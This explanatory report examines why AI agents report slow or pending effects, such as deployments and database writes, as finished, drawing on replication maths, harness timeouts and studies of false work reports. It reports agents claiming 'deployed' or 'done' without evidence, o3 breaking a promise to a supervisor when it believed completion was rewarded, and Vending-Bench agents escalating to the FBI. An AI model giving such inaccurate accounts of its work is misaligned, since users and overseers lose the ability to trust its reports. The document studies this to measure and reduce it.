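Suppose a database keeps each record on three replicas (N = 3), confirms a write once one replica has stored it (W = 1), and reads from one replica (R = 1). The agent changes a customer's address, and the database confirms the write. If the agent then reads the record from a replica chosen uniformly at random before the change spreads, it gets the old address with probability 2/3, because two of the three replicas still have it.

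Even if the agent checks the record, sees the new address and reports the change, the user could then open the same record and find the old address. If the user's read goes to an independently chosen replica, it has a 2/3 chance of returning the old address. The chance that the agent sees the new address and the user then sees the old one is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, or about 22%.

An agent can repeat a read several times and still miss the change. Before the change spreads, five independent reads all miss it with probability (2/3)^5, or about 13%. If the database sends all five reads to the same replica, the probability is 2/3, the same as for a single read.

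A database can rule out these misses by choosing R + W > N. With W = 2 and R = 2, at least two of the three replicas have stored the new address by the time the database confirms the write, so any read of two replicas includes at least one that has it. DBTA's *Eventual Consistency* notes that such a read always retrieves the latest value but may also retrieve older ones, so the database also needs a way to tell which is newest. In general, if exactly W replicas have the new value and the database picks R at random, the probability of a miss is C(N − W, R) / C(N, R), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is 1/3 for W = 1 and R = 2, and zero whenever R + W > N.

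The drawback of a higher W is that more machines must respond. With W = 1, a write needs only one working replica, but with W = 3, a single unreachable replica blocks it.

Some databases answer a read from only one replica, then compare all the known copies in the background and update the stale ones, so that a second read finds the latest value. An agent that writes a new address, reads back the old one, writes the new one again and then sees it may conclude that the first write failed and the second one worked, when its own first read had caused the database to update the stale copy.

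### Who can see the new value

Some databases give each client narrower guarantees. Terry and colleagues described several in 1994 as session guarantees, where a session is one client's series of reads and writes. Under read-your-writes, a client that has updated an item never reads an older value. Under monotonic reads, a client that has seen one value never later reads an older one. In the three-replica example, read-your-writes would let the agent see the new address at once, and monotonic reads would prevent it from seeing the new address and then the old one.

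Neither guarantee covers the user, who is a different client. Read-your-writes can even make the agent's check less informative. Because the agent is certain to see its own change, a successful read confirms that the change exists but not that anyone else can see it yet. If the agent writes through one tool and checks through another, the database may treat the tools as separate clients, and then the guarantee doesn't apply to the check.

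Causal consistency comes closer to what the user needs. The first version of *Eventually Consistent* (Vogels, All Things Distributed, 2007) explains that if process A updates an item and tells process B about it, B's next read returns the new value. An agent's final report is this kind of communication. However, a database can provide the guarantee only if it has a record of the communication, and it normally has no record of a chat message from an agent to a user.

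A store that satisfies R + W > N avoids stale reads in the simple model above, and some stores let the client choose whether to risk them. By 2010, Amazon's SimpleDB had a "read my last write" capability, which DBMS2 (2010) described as essentially read-your-writes. Whether an agent can trust an immediate read depends on the store, its settings, and sometimes an option in the read request.

### Why a domain change can look undone

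The best-known eventually consistent system, according to All Things Distributed, is the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses of machines. Most lookups go through a server called a resolver, which stores each answer for a limited time. When someone changes an address, a resolver may keep giving out the old one until its stored copy expires.

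Suppose a user asks an agent to point a domain at a new web server, and resolvers may store the domain's address for one hour. At 10:00 the agent looks up the current address as a sensible precaution. It makes the change at 10:05 and looks up the domain again at 10:06. Its resolver stored the old address at 10:00 and can return it until 11:00, so the change appears to have failed. If the agent had skipped the first lookup, and nobody else had recently used the resolver to look up the domain, the 10:06 check would have shown the new address.

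The agent can bypass its resolver by querying the domain's own name server. This confirms that the change is in place at the source, but the user's resolver may have stored the old address at 10:04 and could return it until 11:04. Visitors may reach different web servers until the last stored copy expires, and switching off the old server before then could cut some of them off.

### Two opposite errors

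One familiar error is to treat an acknowledgement as proof of the effect. With W = 1, the database can even lose a write it has confirmed, if the only replica with the new address fails permanently before it copies the change to another replica.

An agent can also make the opposite error and take a stale read as proof of failure. Mansoor and colleagues point out that an agent that checks right after a write may read from a replica that doesn't have the update yet, conclude that the write failed and repeat it needlessly. Careful agents are more exposed to this error than careless ones, because an agent has to check to see a stale value.

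A read that doesn't find a write is weaker evidence that the write failed if the agent makes it early. Suppose the reply to a write gets lost, and 95% of such writes have reached one of the three replicas. If the agent reads one replica at random before the change spreads, it misses a successful write with probability 2/3 and always finds nothing if the write failed. After a miss, the probability that the write succeeded is (0.95 × 2/3) / (0.95 × 2/3 + 0.05), or about 93%, so an agent that reported failure would nearly always be wrong. If it waited until a read would miss only 1% of successful writes, a miss would leave just a 16% chance that the write had succeeded. The agent should therefore treat the write's success as "unknown" after an early miss, rather than as true or false.

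The same error occurs with email. AWS warns that on rare occasions SES returns an error for an email it has accepted, so a retry may send a second copy with a different message ID. A similar problem can arise in SMTP while the sending program waits for the 250 reply after the end of the message text. Klensin recommends waiting up to 10 minutes, because giving up too soon typically leads to several copies of a message the server has already accepted. A tool that uses SMTP directly and resends after 30 seconds could easily create such duplicates.

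Setting a customer's address to a given value is idempotent, so a needless retry usually does no harm. But a supplier who receives the contract twice may not know which copy to sign.

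## Why do agents report pending effects as finished?

A coding agent pushed a fix to a code repository and then reported that production, the live version of the service, was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes this as case r4587, taken from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, shared with the developers' consent.

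### What the agent could see in case r4587

After the push, the agent could see that the repository had accepted the new commit (a saved version of the code with its own identifier). This showed that the fix was available to build, but not that a build had begun.

The agent also had the result of a promotion, the step that puts a finished build into production. The result was healthy, but it was for an older commit. Comparing the two commit identifiers would have shown the agent that the result did not cover the fix. The error resembles the stuck Kubernetes rollout, in which a website keeps loading because the old replicas are still serving it.

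The agent then reported the new build as "deployed". Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started. The agent could have seen from the records available before the report that it had no evidence for "deployed", but it would have needed another query to learn the new build's status.

Yang and colleagues worked from transcripts and could not restore the original systems, and they caution that their cases do not establish a single technical cause. The possible causes are the rule that ends a run, the way the harness handles slow commands, the way the model interprets early replies, and training that rewards apparent success.

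### The run ends when the model stops calling tools

Under the stopping rule that Bolin and Anthropic describe, a run ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that many other harnesses also use the model's output to help decide when to stop. In one of its examples, a task in a simulated telecom service required a connection speed of at least 200 Mbps. The measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, but the model called a function named "done" and the run stopped.

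Another problem is that the agent may have nothing useful to do until a pending job ends. *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks for a security review of a code change and a look at some test logs. The agent starts a second agent for the review and gets back only an identifier and a note that the work is running in the background. It reads the logs, then tells the user that they look clean and that it is waiting for the review. When the review ends, the harness inserts the result into the conversation as a new message, and the agent reports two security issues. If the harness did not insert the result, the message about waiting would have been the final report, and the user would have had to ask again to learn about the two issues.

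Some harnesses deliberately end the run before background work finishes. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a supervisor agent start other agents in the background. The supervisor immediately receives a task identifier and can keep talking to the user, as LangChain's *Running Subagents in the Background* explains. A LangChain prompt for this setup instructs the model to start the job, give the user its identifier and stop. The model should check the job only when the user asks, and if the job is still running, tell the user so and stop again.

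The supervisor doesn't wait for background work because an hour-long job would keep it from responding to its user for an hour. Newer versions can wake an idle supervisor when the work finishes or fails, according to LangChain's *Async subagents*. This feature is still in beta and works only if both agents run on the same deployment.

The stopping rule explains why an agent can report before the effect occurs, but not why it reports the effect as done. LangChain's prompt asks for an early but accurate report that a job with a certain identifier has started. The agent in case r4587 could likewise have written that it had pushed the fix but not yet confirmed the deployment.

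There is also some evidence that models rarely end a run by declaring completion too soon. Wang and colleagues ran eight model configurations on 12 scenarios in scheduling and customer support. In one setup, the model had to mark its progress, and the harness used the marker to decide when to stop. A premature claim of completion ended 1.6% of these runs, while a missing marker ended 22.7%. But the scenarios did not center on slow jobs, so premature claims could be more common when an agent has to wait.

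A more direct test would give the same agent the same slow jobs in two harnesses, only one of which wakes the agent when a job ends. If the agent reported jobs as finished too early just as often in both harnesses, the lack of a wake-up would not be the main cause.

### The harness cuts the wait short or hides the process

An agent may try to wait for an effect to finish but be unable to because its harness limits how long a command can run. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different team from the one behind case r4587, tested how eight harnesses launch commands on Linux.

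| Harness | What happens to a long command |
|---|---|
| Codex CLI | The tool returns after 10 seconds |
| mini-SWE-agent | The harness kills the command after 30 seconds |
| Claude Code | The command moves to the background after 120 seconds |
| OpenCode | The harness terminates the command after 120 seconds |
| Gemini CLI | The harness terminates the command after 300 idle seconds |
| Goose, Aider, Terminus 2 | No time limit |

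If a job's duration again follows an exponential distribution with a median of 4 minutes, and the agent runs it as an ordinary command, only about 3% of such jobs would end within Codex CLI's 10 seconds. The agent would nearly always get control back while the job was still running. About 8% would end within mini-SWE-agent's time limit and 29% within OpenCode's, and both harnesses would kill the rest. An agent that assumes its job is still running after the time limit would therefore nearly always be right under Codex CLI but wrong under the other two.

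These limits matter most when the command itself does the work. They rarely affect a command that only triggers a deployment on another machine, because that command returns almost immediately.

Agents often get control back before a command has ended. *RECEIPT* analyzes public runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and counts calls in which the command timed out, moved to the background, was still running when the harness checked, or had to be stopped. At least one such call occurred in 56.1% of runs with harnesses that send keystrokes to a persistent terminal through a multiplexer, compared with 8.5% of runs with harnesses that connect to commands through simple pipes.

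A harness can also stop a process without notifying the agent. The researchers tested this with a small program that logged a heartbeat every two seconds, so they could tell when it ended. On Windows, a sub-agent in Claude Code started the program in the harness's background mode, where it should have run for 150 seconds. Claude Code killed the program when the sub-agent returned, after only 2 to 6 seconds, and gave no notice. If the sub-agent had reported that the program was running in the background, that report would have become false moments later. The program did finish when the sub-agent launched it through the shell's own background commands.

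Codex CLI produced a similar mismatch. It killed a 100-second program after 10 to 14 seconds, and the agent then described the program as "still running". Across four other ways of launching the program, the agent always answered "still running" or "unknown". Some of these answers were wrong or unhelpful, but none claimed that the program had finished early. Hiding a process can therefore make an agent's account of it unreliable without making the agent claim success.

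#### How agents wait in real work

*RECEIPT* also draws on the logs of six developers who build and operate a commercial document-review agent. Over three months, their 107 interactive Claude Code sessions contained 52,953 shell calls, and the harness ended 81 of them at a time limit. Two annotators classified these 81 calls separately and agreed that in 27 of them, the agent had written a loop to wait for the result of a build, an automated test pipeline or a background task. The logs also contain 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still running.

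In these cases, the agents apparently treated the work as unfinished and tried to find out when it would end. The harness interrupted that attempt in the 27 loops. These figures cover how agents waited but not what they told users afterwards. Timeouts were rare, at about one in 650 shell calls, so they could explain a large share of premature reports only if such reports were also rare or clustered around slow jobs.

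#### What happened when agents could see more

The best experimental evidence that visibility affects reports comes from a related problem. Some programs prompt the user before they act, for example to confirm deleting a file. Most harnesses in *RECEIPT* close a program's input when no terminal is attached, so the program can't receive an answer. It may then skip the action but still exit with a success code, which the agent believes.

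*RECEIPT* proposes a repair, also named Receipt, for cases where a program is waiting for input. It keeps the input open, uses the operating system to detect what the program is waiting for, and tells the agent. The researchers tested it on 15 tasks in which the program needs an answer to a question before it performs the requested action. Five models attempted each task three times, for a total of 225 runs. False claims of success fell from 34 with closed input to 9 with Receipt.

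Another version interrupted the waiting program in the same way but replaced the explanation with a one-line notice, and it produced 20 false claims. Since both versions used the same detector, much of the improvement probably came from the explanation. With one of the models, the researchers also tried telling the agent to verify the goal before finishing. With closed input, this reduced false claims only from 6 to 5 in 45 runs, which suggests that telling the agent to verify helps less than giving it better information.

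A program waiting for an answer differs from a pending job, though, because it will never finish if nobody replies, while the job may well finish on its own. Receipt reads the state of processes on the agent's own machine, so it can't detect whether another company's server has started a build. The five models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, are also well behind current ones. The drop from 34 to 9 is good evidence that agents report more accurately when they can see what a process is doing, but it doesn't measure how much such visibility would help with delayed effects.

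Poor visibility can also lead an agent to report completion too late. In a forum post, *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING" for completed background commands*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes commands that had visibly finished in the terminal. The harness kept returning "RUNNING" with no output, and the agent polled until the user cancelled it. This is one user's account of one fault.

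If hidden state were the main cause, premature reports should become rare in a harness that has no time limit and shows the live status of every job. If they persisted there, that would suggest the model is the cause.

### The model reads "queued" or "started" as success

A tool that has sent an email and a tool that has only started a video render can return similar replies. tianpan.co's *The Async Tool Call Your Agent Fired and Forgot* argues that this encourages models to treat a job ID as the result. Tool descriptions usually list the inputs a tool takes and the data it returns, but they have no standard place to state whether the work will be finished when the tool replies. A developer can add a sentence such as "starts a render job and returns the job ID", but a model choosing among dozens of tools may give it little weight. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a practitioner's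 argument rather than measurements.

Wang and colleagues provide some experimental evidence. They wrote task histories in advance, stopped them at fixed points and asked models to label how far the task had progressed. For example, if a user wants to move a meeting and notify the participants, the task is unfinished when the meeting has moved but the participants haven't been notified. They determined the correct label from the state of the simulated system before looking at the model's answer.

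In one test, a tool that the model needed for an unfinished task was withdrawn, and the remaining step was assigned to another system. No further work was done on the task, but the rate of false completion reports rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine model configurations.

This situation resembles handing a job to a queue. The models may have used "completed" to mean that their own part was over, not that the remaining step was done, much as an employee might call a task done after forwarding it to another department. Either way, the claim is false to a user who wants the participants notified.

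The test is limited evidence about pending effects. The researchers changed two things at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of the handover. The models were also choosing a label for software to read, and they might have been more careful in a message to a person.

#### Evidence that models also report too late

Wang and colleagues added progress labels to τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, and examined the five model configurations that were least accurate in the middle of a task. When these configurations gave a valid but wrong label at that stage, they chose one for a stage before any action had taken place in 82–90% of cases, and claimed completion in only 10–18%. These results suggest that models don't take every normal reply for success, since most of their errors about progress would then be premature claims of completion.

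Some newer models instead labeled finished tasks as unfinished. After the researchers removed a formatting wrapper that their strict scoring rejected, GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint but at only 48.1% of checkpoints after the task was complete. All of its wrong labels after completion named an earlier stage. A current model may therefore be more likely to describe finished work as unfinished than the reverse, at least when it can see the results of its own actions. These tasks don't show how it would treat a job whose result it can't see yet.

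LangChain lists a related fault in its troubleshooting advice, in which a supervisor repeats a job's status from earlier in the conversation without checking again. The supervisor wrongly assumes that the status still holds. If the job was "running" at the earlier check and has since finished, the supervisor will report it as still running, which is the reverse of reporting completion too early. LangChain warns the model in its prompt that such statuses are "ALWAYS stale".

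An experiment could test the effect of wording by keeping the job and the harness fixed and varying only the tool's first reply, which could be "success", "queued", or "queued, not yet started, and may still fail". If clearer wording did not reduce premature reports, misreading would be an unlikely cause. Researchers could also ask the model whether the job had finished. If it answered "no" and then reported the work as done, it would have understood the reply, so the problem would lie in how it writes reports.

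#### An example from ClickUp

ClickUp is a project-management service with an AI agent that can create tasks. In a post on the company's feedback site, *ClickUp AI Agent Shows Tasks Created While Request Is Still Processing*, Singh describes times when the agent reported that the tasks already existed while the original request still showed as running. Singh could not tell whether the tasks existed, the agent had replied too early, or the request was stuck, and warns that this uncertainty could lead to duplicate requests or missed tasks.

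A model that mistook "started" for "created" would behave this way. But the agent could also have been right and the display out of date, as in the Antigravity report. A user who saw only the two conflicting messages would need to check whether the tasks existed.

*Broken Task Creation Workflow in ClickUp AI (Freelance Timeline Sentinel)* (Hernández, 2026) describes a second ClickUp user, whose agent kept giving assurances such as "This will take five minutes" for more than an hour but never created the list or any tasks. The agent was promising future work rather than claiming it was finished, but the result for the user was similar, because the messages didn't show that no work was coming.

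### Training may reward apparent success

Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Whether this encourages premature reports depends on what the grader checks and when.

The 4-minute job from earlier succeeds 95% of the time. A hasty agent reports success after 30 seconds, while a patient agent waits for a terminal state and reports it accurately. Three simple graders would reward the two agents as follows.

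| What earns the reward | Hasty agent | Patient agent |
|---|---|---|
| The final message claims success | 100% of runs | 95% of runs |
| The effect exists when the session ends | 8% of runs | 95% of runs |
| The effect exists the next day | 95% of runs | 95% of runs |

A grader that reads only the message rewards the hasty agent more, because the patient agent loses its reward whenever it honestly reports a failure. A grader that checks the effect as soon as the session ends rewards the patient agent much more. A check the next day rewards both equally, unless the developer also penalizes long runs, in which case the hasty agent earns more. Depending on the grader, training could teach agents to wait or to report too early, even if nobody intended to reward false claims.

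There is good evidence that training can make a model sensitive to what it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version further on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

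The researchers then gave the copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

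Højmark and colleagues show that a model can give up honesty to complete a task when it believes that completion earns the reward. But breaking a promise in order to finish is different from claiming that unfinished work is done, and the experiment does not test how a model reports a job that is still running. The intermediate versions also lacked the safety training that a released model receives. The result makes the training explanation more plausible for delayed effects, but does not show that it is correct.

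Evidence about graders that read text is more relevant, and it suggests that confident wording can mislead some AI judges but not all. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict the replies of an agent's tools learned to add assurances of success, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making its predictions more accurate. They also cite tests with a GPT-4 judge in which a fixed, persuasive answer with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

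Newer models label many finished tasks as unfinished, which also counts somewhat against this explanation. They would be unlikely to do this if training had given them a general habit of claiming success. The habit could still be limited to final messages, which a grader is more likely to read than a progress label added by researchers.

Researchers could test the training explanation by giving slow jobs to successive checkpoints from one training run. An increase in premature reports as training went on would support the explanation, especially if the grader read only the final message. If the rate stayed flat or fell, the cause would more likely be something else.

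### Which explanation fits case r4587?

Hidden state doesn't explain case r4587 well, because the relevant information was available. The promotion result included the commit it applied to, and later checks found the old process.

The stopping rule may have contributed, because it allowed the agent to end its run without waiting for the new build, which had not started when the agent wrote its report. But the rule did not require the agent to write "deployed".

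A misreading seems the most likely of the four explanations. The agent applied a genuine report of success to the wrong commit, rather than simply taking "queued" to mean "finished". Clearer wording for pending jobs might not have prevented this, because the report described a deployment that had succeeded.

The transcript doesn't show whether training made the agent more willing to accept that result. A model with no tendency to please a grader could make the same mistake by failing to compare two identifiers.

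## How often do agents' reports claim more than has happened?

In case r4587, an agent reported a deployment that had not begun, but one case can't show how often this happens. Several studies have compared agents' reports with records of the work. Premature completion reports are only one of the many kinds of error they count, which also include wrong totals and unsupported explanations.

One way to tell premature reports from other false ones is to ask whether the claim could have come true if the agent had waited. A claim that a site is live could come true if the site is still building, but waiting won't make a failed bug fix work.

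### Unfaithful claims in 435 work reports

Yang and colleagues drew a random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions and selected one report from each session where they could. They excluded reports that were outside the study's scope or too unclear to classify, which left 435. One researcher labeled each report by comparing it with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They called a claim unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established.

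By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The rate per claim is lower because a report usually makes several claims. The accuracy figures for FaithDetector, the team's automated detector, cover 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports and imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful.

This standard suits pending effects because it depends on what the agent had established when it wrote the report. An agent that writes "deployed" straight after a push has claimed more than its records support, even if the deployment succeeds ten minutes later. But the 37.24% figure covers every type of claim, so it doesn't show how many of the 162 reports were premature.

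The annotators also accepted some claims about effects that the agent had not checked. One agent reported that installing a package had generated a file, and the annotators accepted this as a normal side effect of the command. Where a push normally triggers a deployment, they could by the same reasoning accept a claim that code had been deployed when the deployment was still unfinished.

Yang and colleagues caution that 37.24% describes their sample and is not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. The developers in SWE-chat are also early adopters who work in public repositories and chose to share their logs.

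### Errors that developers caught

A much larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), counted errors that developers objected to in 20,574 coding sessions, including some from SWE-chat. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back, and to label what had gone wrong.

Agents had misreported the status of their own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes that drew an objection. That is about 3,640 episodes, or roughly one for every six sessions. Because the percentage covers only episodes that drew an objection, it doesn't measure how often agents' reports were wrong overall.

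Tang and colleagues mention agents that claimed an upload or deployment had succeeded when the next turn showed it had not. Uploads and deployments can be slow, so some of these reports may have been premature, but the study does not count those separately. It also misses premature reports when the effect arrives before the developer checks, because the developer then has nothing to object to.

Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so inaccurate reports may not have become more common. The rise in share is not statistically significant for either code-editor agents or command-line agents when the two groups are analyzed separately. Inaccurate self-reporting makes up a larger share of episodes among command-line agents (26.66%, compared with 20.36% among code-editor agents),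 and command-line agents account for more of the later sessions, which could explain part of the overall rise.

#### The closest categories

Yang and colleagues took 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' annotations and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They sorted 339 such claims into eleven types. Most (235, or 69.3%) overstated the task's success in some way. Two of the eleven types are closest to premature completion.

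"Intermediate Results as Functional Proof" covers 56 claims (16.5%) in which the agent treated a real step or check as proof of a further effect that it had not established. In one published example, a rebuilt plugin passed a 19-millisecond test that used a stand-in for the real service. The agent reported that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. In another, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every command that would have created them. An agent that treats a queued job as finished would also fit this description, but the published examples are different because waiting would not have made either claim true.

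"Artifact State Attribution Errors" covers 12 claims (3.5%), in which the agent credited work or a result to the wrong version of something. Case r4587 is one of them. In another, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR" (pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project). That pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix, so waiting would not have helped either.

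Among the examples that Yang and colleagues describe for these two types, only r4587 involves a pending effect. The two counts therefore can't be used to estimate how many reports were premature. They include many claims that would have stayed false however long the agent waited, and some premature reports may belong to other types, such as the 110 claims that overstated how complete the work was.

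#### The cost of a challenged report

Yang and colleagues also traced what happened after users challenged a report, in 286 cases.

| Follow-up | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Recorded time (minutes) | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The recorded time covers the agent's responses and tool calls but not the gaps before the user's next message, so it does not measure how much of the user's time was lost. It often includes time spent on repairs as well as on correcting the report. In one case, an agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository, then had to find the right one, push again and check the result.

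Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% of messages sampled from other sessions. Users may also be annoyed that the software still doesn't work, so the inaccurate report may not explain the whole difference.

A premature report could do little harm if the job finishes a minute later and nobody notices the error, but it could do much more if the user has already deleted the old copy of some data.

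### Success claims after failed tasks

In a benchmark, software can check the outcome without waiting for a user to complain. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzed 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench. It calls a run a false success if the agent's closing message claims a completed action but the final state shows that the task failed.

Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 (35.6%) were false successes. In 753 others, the agent acknowledged that it could not finish or handed the customer over, and the remaining 361 were ambiguous. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

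These percentages are shares of failed runs, but a user who reads "done" doesn't know whether the run failed. The 616 false successes were 6.2% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all success claims were false.

False successes made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. Advani cautions that the telecom result comes from a single setting with 15 cases. If the presence of someone who can check the outcome does discourage false claims, delayed effects would lack this protection, because nobody can confirm them yet.

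On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and shopping, Advani found that agents claimed success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. This figure covers only runs in which the agent recorded a status. The models, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are much older than today's.

Neither percentage separately counts claims about effects that are still pending. In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund to their card, but the database has no record of it. If the database had contained a matching record, the agent would have passed the benchmark's check. At a real airline, the record might only start the refund, and the money could take days to arrive. Because the benchmark counts the record as the completed refund, it can't detect when an agent reports a refund as complete too early.

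Advani also tested whether language models could identify false successes on τ²-bench by reading the transcripts. The best of five models scored 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models tended to take confident closing language as evidence of completion. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but researchers would need to validate any model they used to count premature reports.

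*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) found that agents left files unopened in 67.9% of file-review runs and gave misleading reports in 80.4% of those runs. An unread file is unfinished work, though, so these rates don't measure how often agents report pending effects as complete.

#### A label for unknown outcomes

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has a label that more closely matches this error. The benchmark contains 596 records of agent runs and labels twelve kinds of risky step, including reporting success when the outcome was a failure, incomplete, only partly complete or unknown.

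A premature report would get this label because the outcome of a pending effect is unknown. A claim that an email was sent after the email tool had returned an error would also get it. The agent in that second case has ignored evidence of failure, while an agent with a pending job does not yet have a final result.

The benchmark also can't show how often agents make these errors, because most of its records are synthetic and the researchers planted errors in them to test whether other models could find them. The best model scored below 37 out of 100 at locating the risky steps and naming their exact type, compared with about 73 for trained people.

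### Progress labels during a task

A final report gives only one chance to see whether an agent thinks its work is complete. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues required agents on τ²-bench to end every message to the customer with one of four tags:

- **NEEDS_INFO**: the agent is still gathering information
- **READY**: the agent is about to act, but nothing has changed yet
- **POST_OBS**: something has changed, but the task is not done
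- **COMPLETED**: nothing remains to be done

The researchers found the correct tag by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the simulated system and reading its state. The state is the same for the first two tags, so they counted either one as correct if the agent had not yet acted.

Of the eleven model configurations that ran the full set of telecom tasks, four usually left the tag out. Among those that included it, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at 90.6–99.4% of checkpoints before acting and 87.3–88.9% after completion, but only 5.8–11.5% in the middle of a task.

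The weakest configurations claimed completion too early in only 10–18% of their well-formed mid-task errors. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were wrong at around nine in ten mid-task checkpoints, so premature claims still made up roughly 9–17% of their mid-task tags.

The newest models tend to claim less than has happened. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 often labeled finished tasks as unfinished. They scored 74–100% in the middle of tasks and 48–64% after completion, when every wrong tag was for an earlier stage.

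Some of this under-reporting may be sensible. In twenty of the telecom tasks, the agent must transfer the customer to a human. The benchmark counts these tasks as complete after the transfer, although the customer's problem remains. The models' accuracy differed on these tasks, which suggests that they may read COMPLETED as "problem solved". On the other tasks, they nearly always named an earlier stage until the customer said something suggesting the problem was resolved. The researchers identified these customer messages only by keywords, and they do not conclude that caution causes the under-reporting.

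An agent that treated a queued job this way would wait for evidence of the effect before claiming it had happened. But the earlier test, in which another system took over the remaining step, suggests that agents don't wait.

Neither result shows how agents would label a pending effect, and the four tags don't fit one well. When an agent has queued a job and has nothing left to do, both POST_OBS and COMPLETED describe part of the situation. Replaying the conversation also works only if the system's state depends solely on what the agent and customer have done. A job that finishes by itself after four minutes could have one status in the original run and another in the replay.

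### Figures from system cards

AI developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what they found. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding work.

Digital Applied (2026) quotes related figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In one evaluation, models summarized a coding session in which tests were failing and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

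This is a large improvement, but it came on a task where the record already contains evidence of failure. A pending job leaves no failed test in the record, so to report it accurately, the agent has to notice that evidence of success is missing, which may be harder than admitting to a visible failure.

Other results from the two companies are less specific. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often follows instructions to make claims it knows are false. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model drew about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These flags cover misaligned behavior in general, so they don't measure how often the models falsely claim completion.

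### Why the general rates cannot stand in

None of these studies isolates pending effects, so none measures how often agents report such effects as complete too early. The general rates don't set useful limits either. If 22 of Yang and colleagues' 435 reports (about 5%) concerned a pending effect, all 22 or none of them could be among the 162 unfaithful reports. The overall rate of 37.24% is therefore compatible with agents always or never reporting pending effects too early.

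Studies can also classify the same early report differently depending on when the outcome is checked. If an agent reports "done" at 30 seconds and the job succeeds at four minutes, a check at one minute would contradict the report, but a check at five minutes would support it.

| Method | Would it count the early report as an error? |
|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, sampled reports | Yes, if the annotators decide that the records did not support "done" |
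| Yang and colleagues, admitted claims | Only if the user challenges the claim and the agent admits the error |
| Tang and colleagues | Only if the developer objects in the conversation |
| Advani | Only if the check of the final state comes before the job ends |

It isn't clear whether agents overclaim more or less often about pending effects than about other work. A pending job produces no error message to contradict "done", which could make a false claim more likely. But a reply such as "queued" shows that work remains, and the newest models on τ²-bench often waited to call a task complete until the customer seemed to confirm that it was.

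## How do agents perform when results are deliberately delayed?

Studies of agents' reports on real work mix pending effects with many other errors. In a controlled experiment, researchers decide when each result arrives, so they know what was still pending when the agent acted. They have built delays into a simulated shop, software tools, teams of agents and web pages that change by themselves.

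### A simulated shop with late deliveries

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent ordered goods from suppliers by email and instructed a second agent to stock the machine. After ordering, the first agent received a confirmation with an expected arrival date. The goods came a few days later, and it got another email once they were in storage.

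In failed runs, the agent usually assumed that its order had arrived as soon as the expected date came, although the delivery could happen later that day. It told the second agent to stock the machine in the morning, which produced an error because the goods weren't there.

Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but several agents treated the error as a crisis. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it was closing the business, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini later wrote that it was advancing to the next day but didn't call the tool that would do so. It failed to call any tool correctly for about 1,300 messages.

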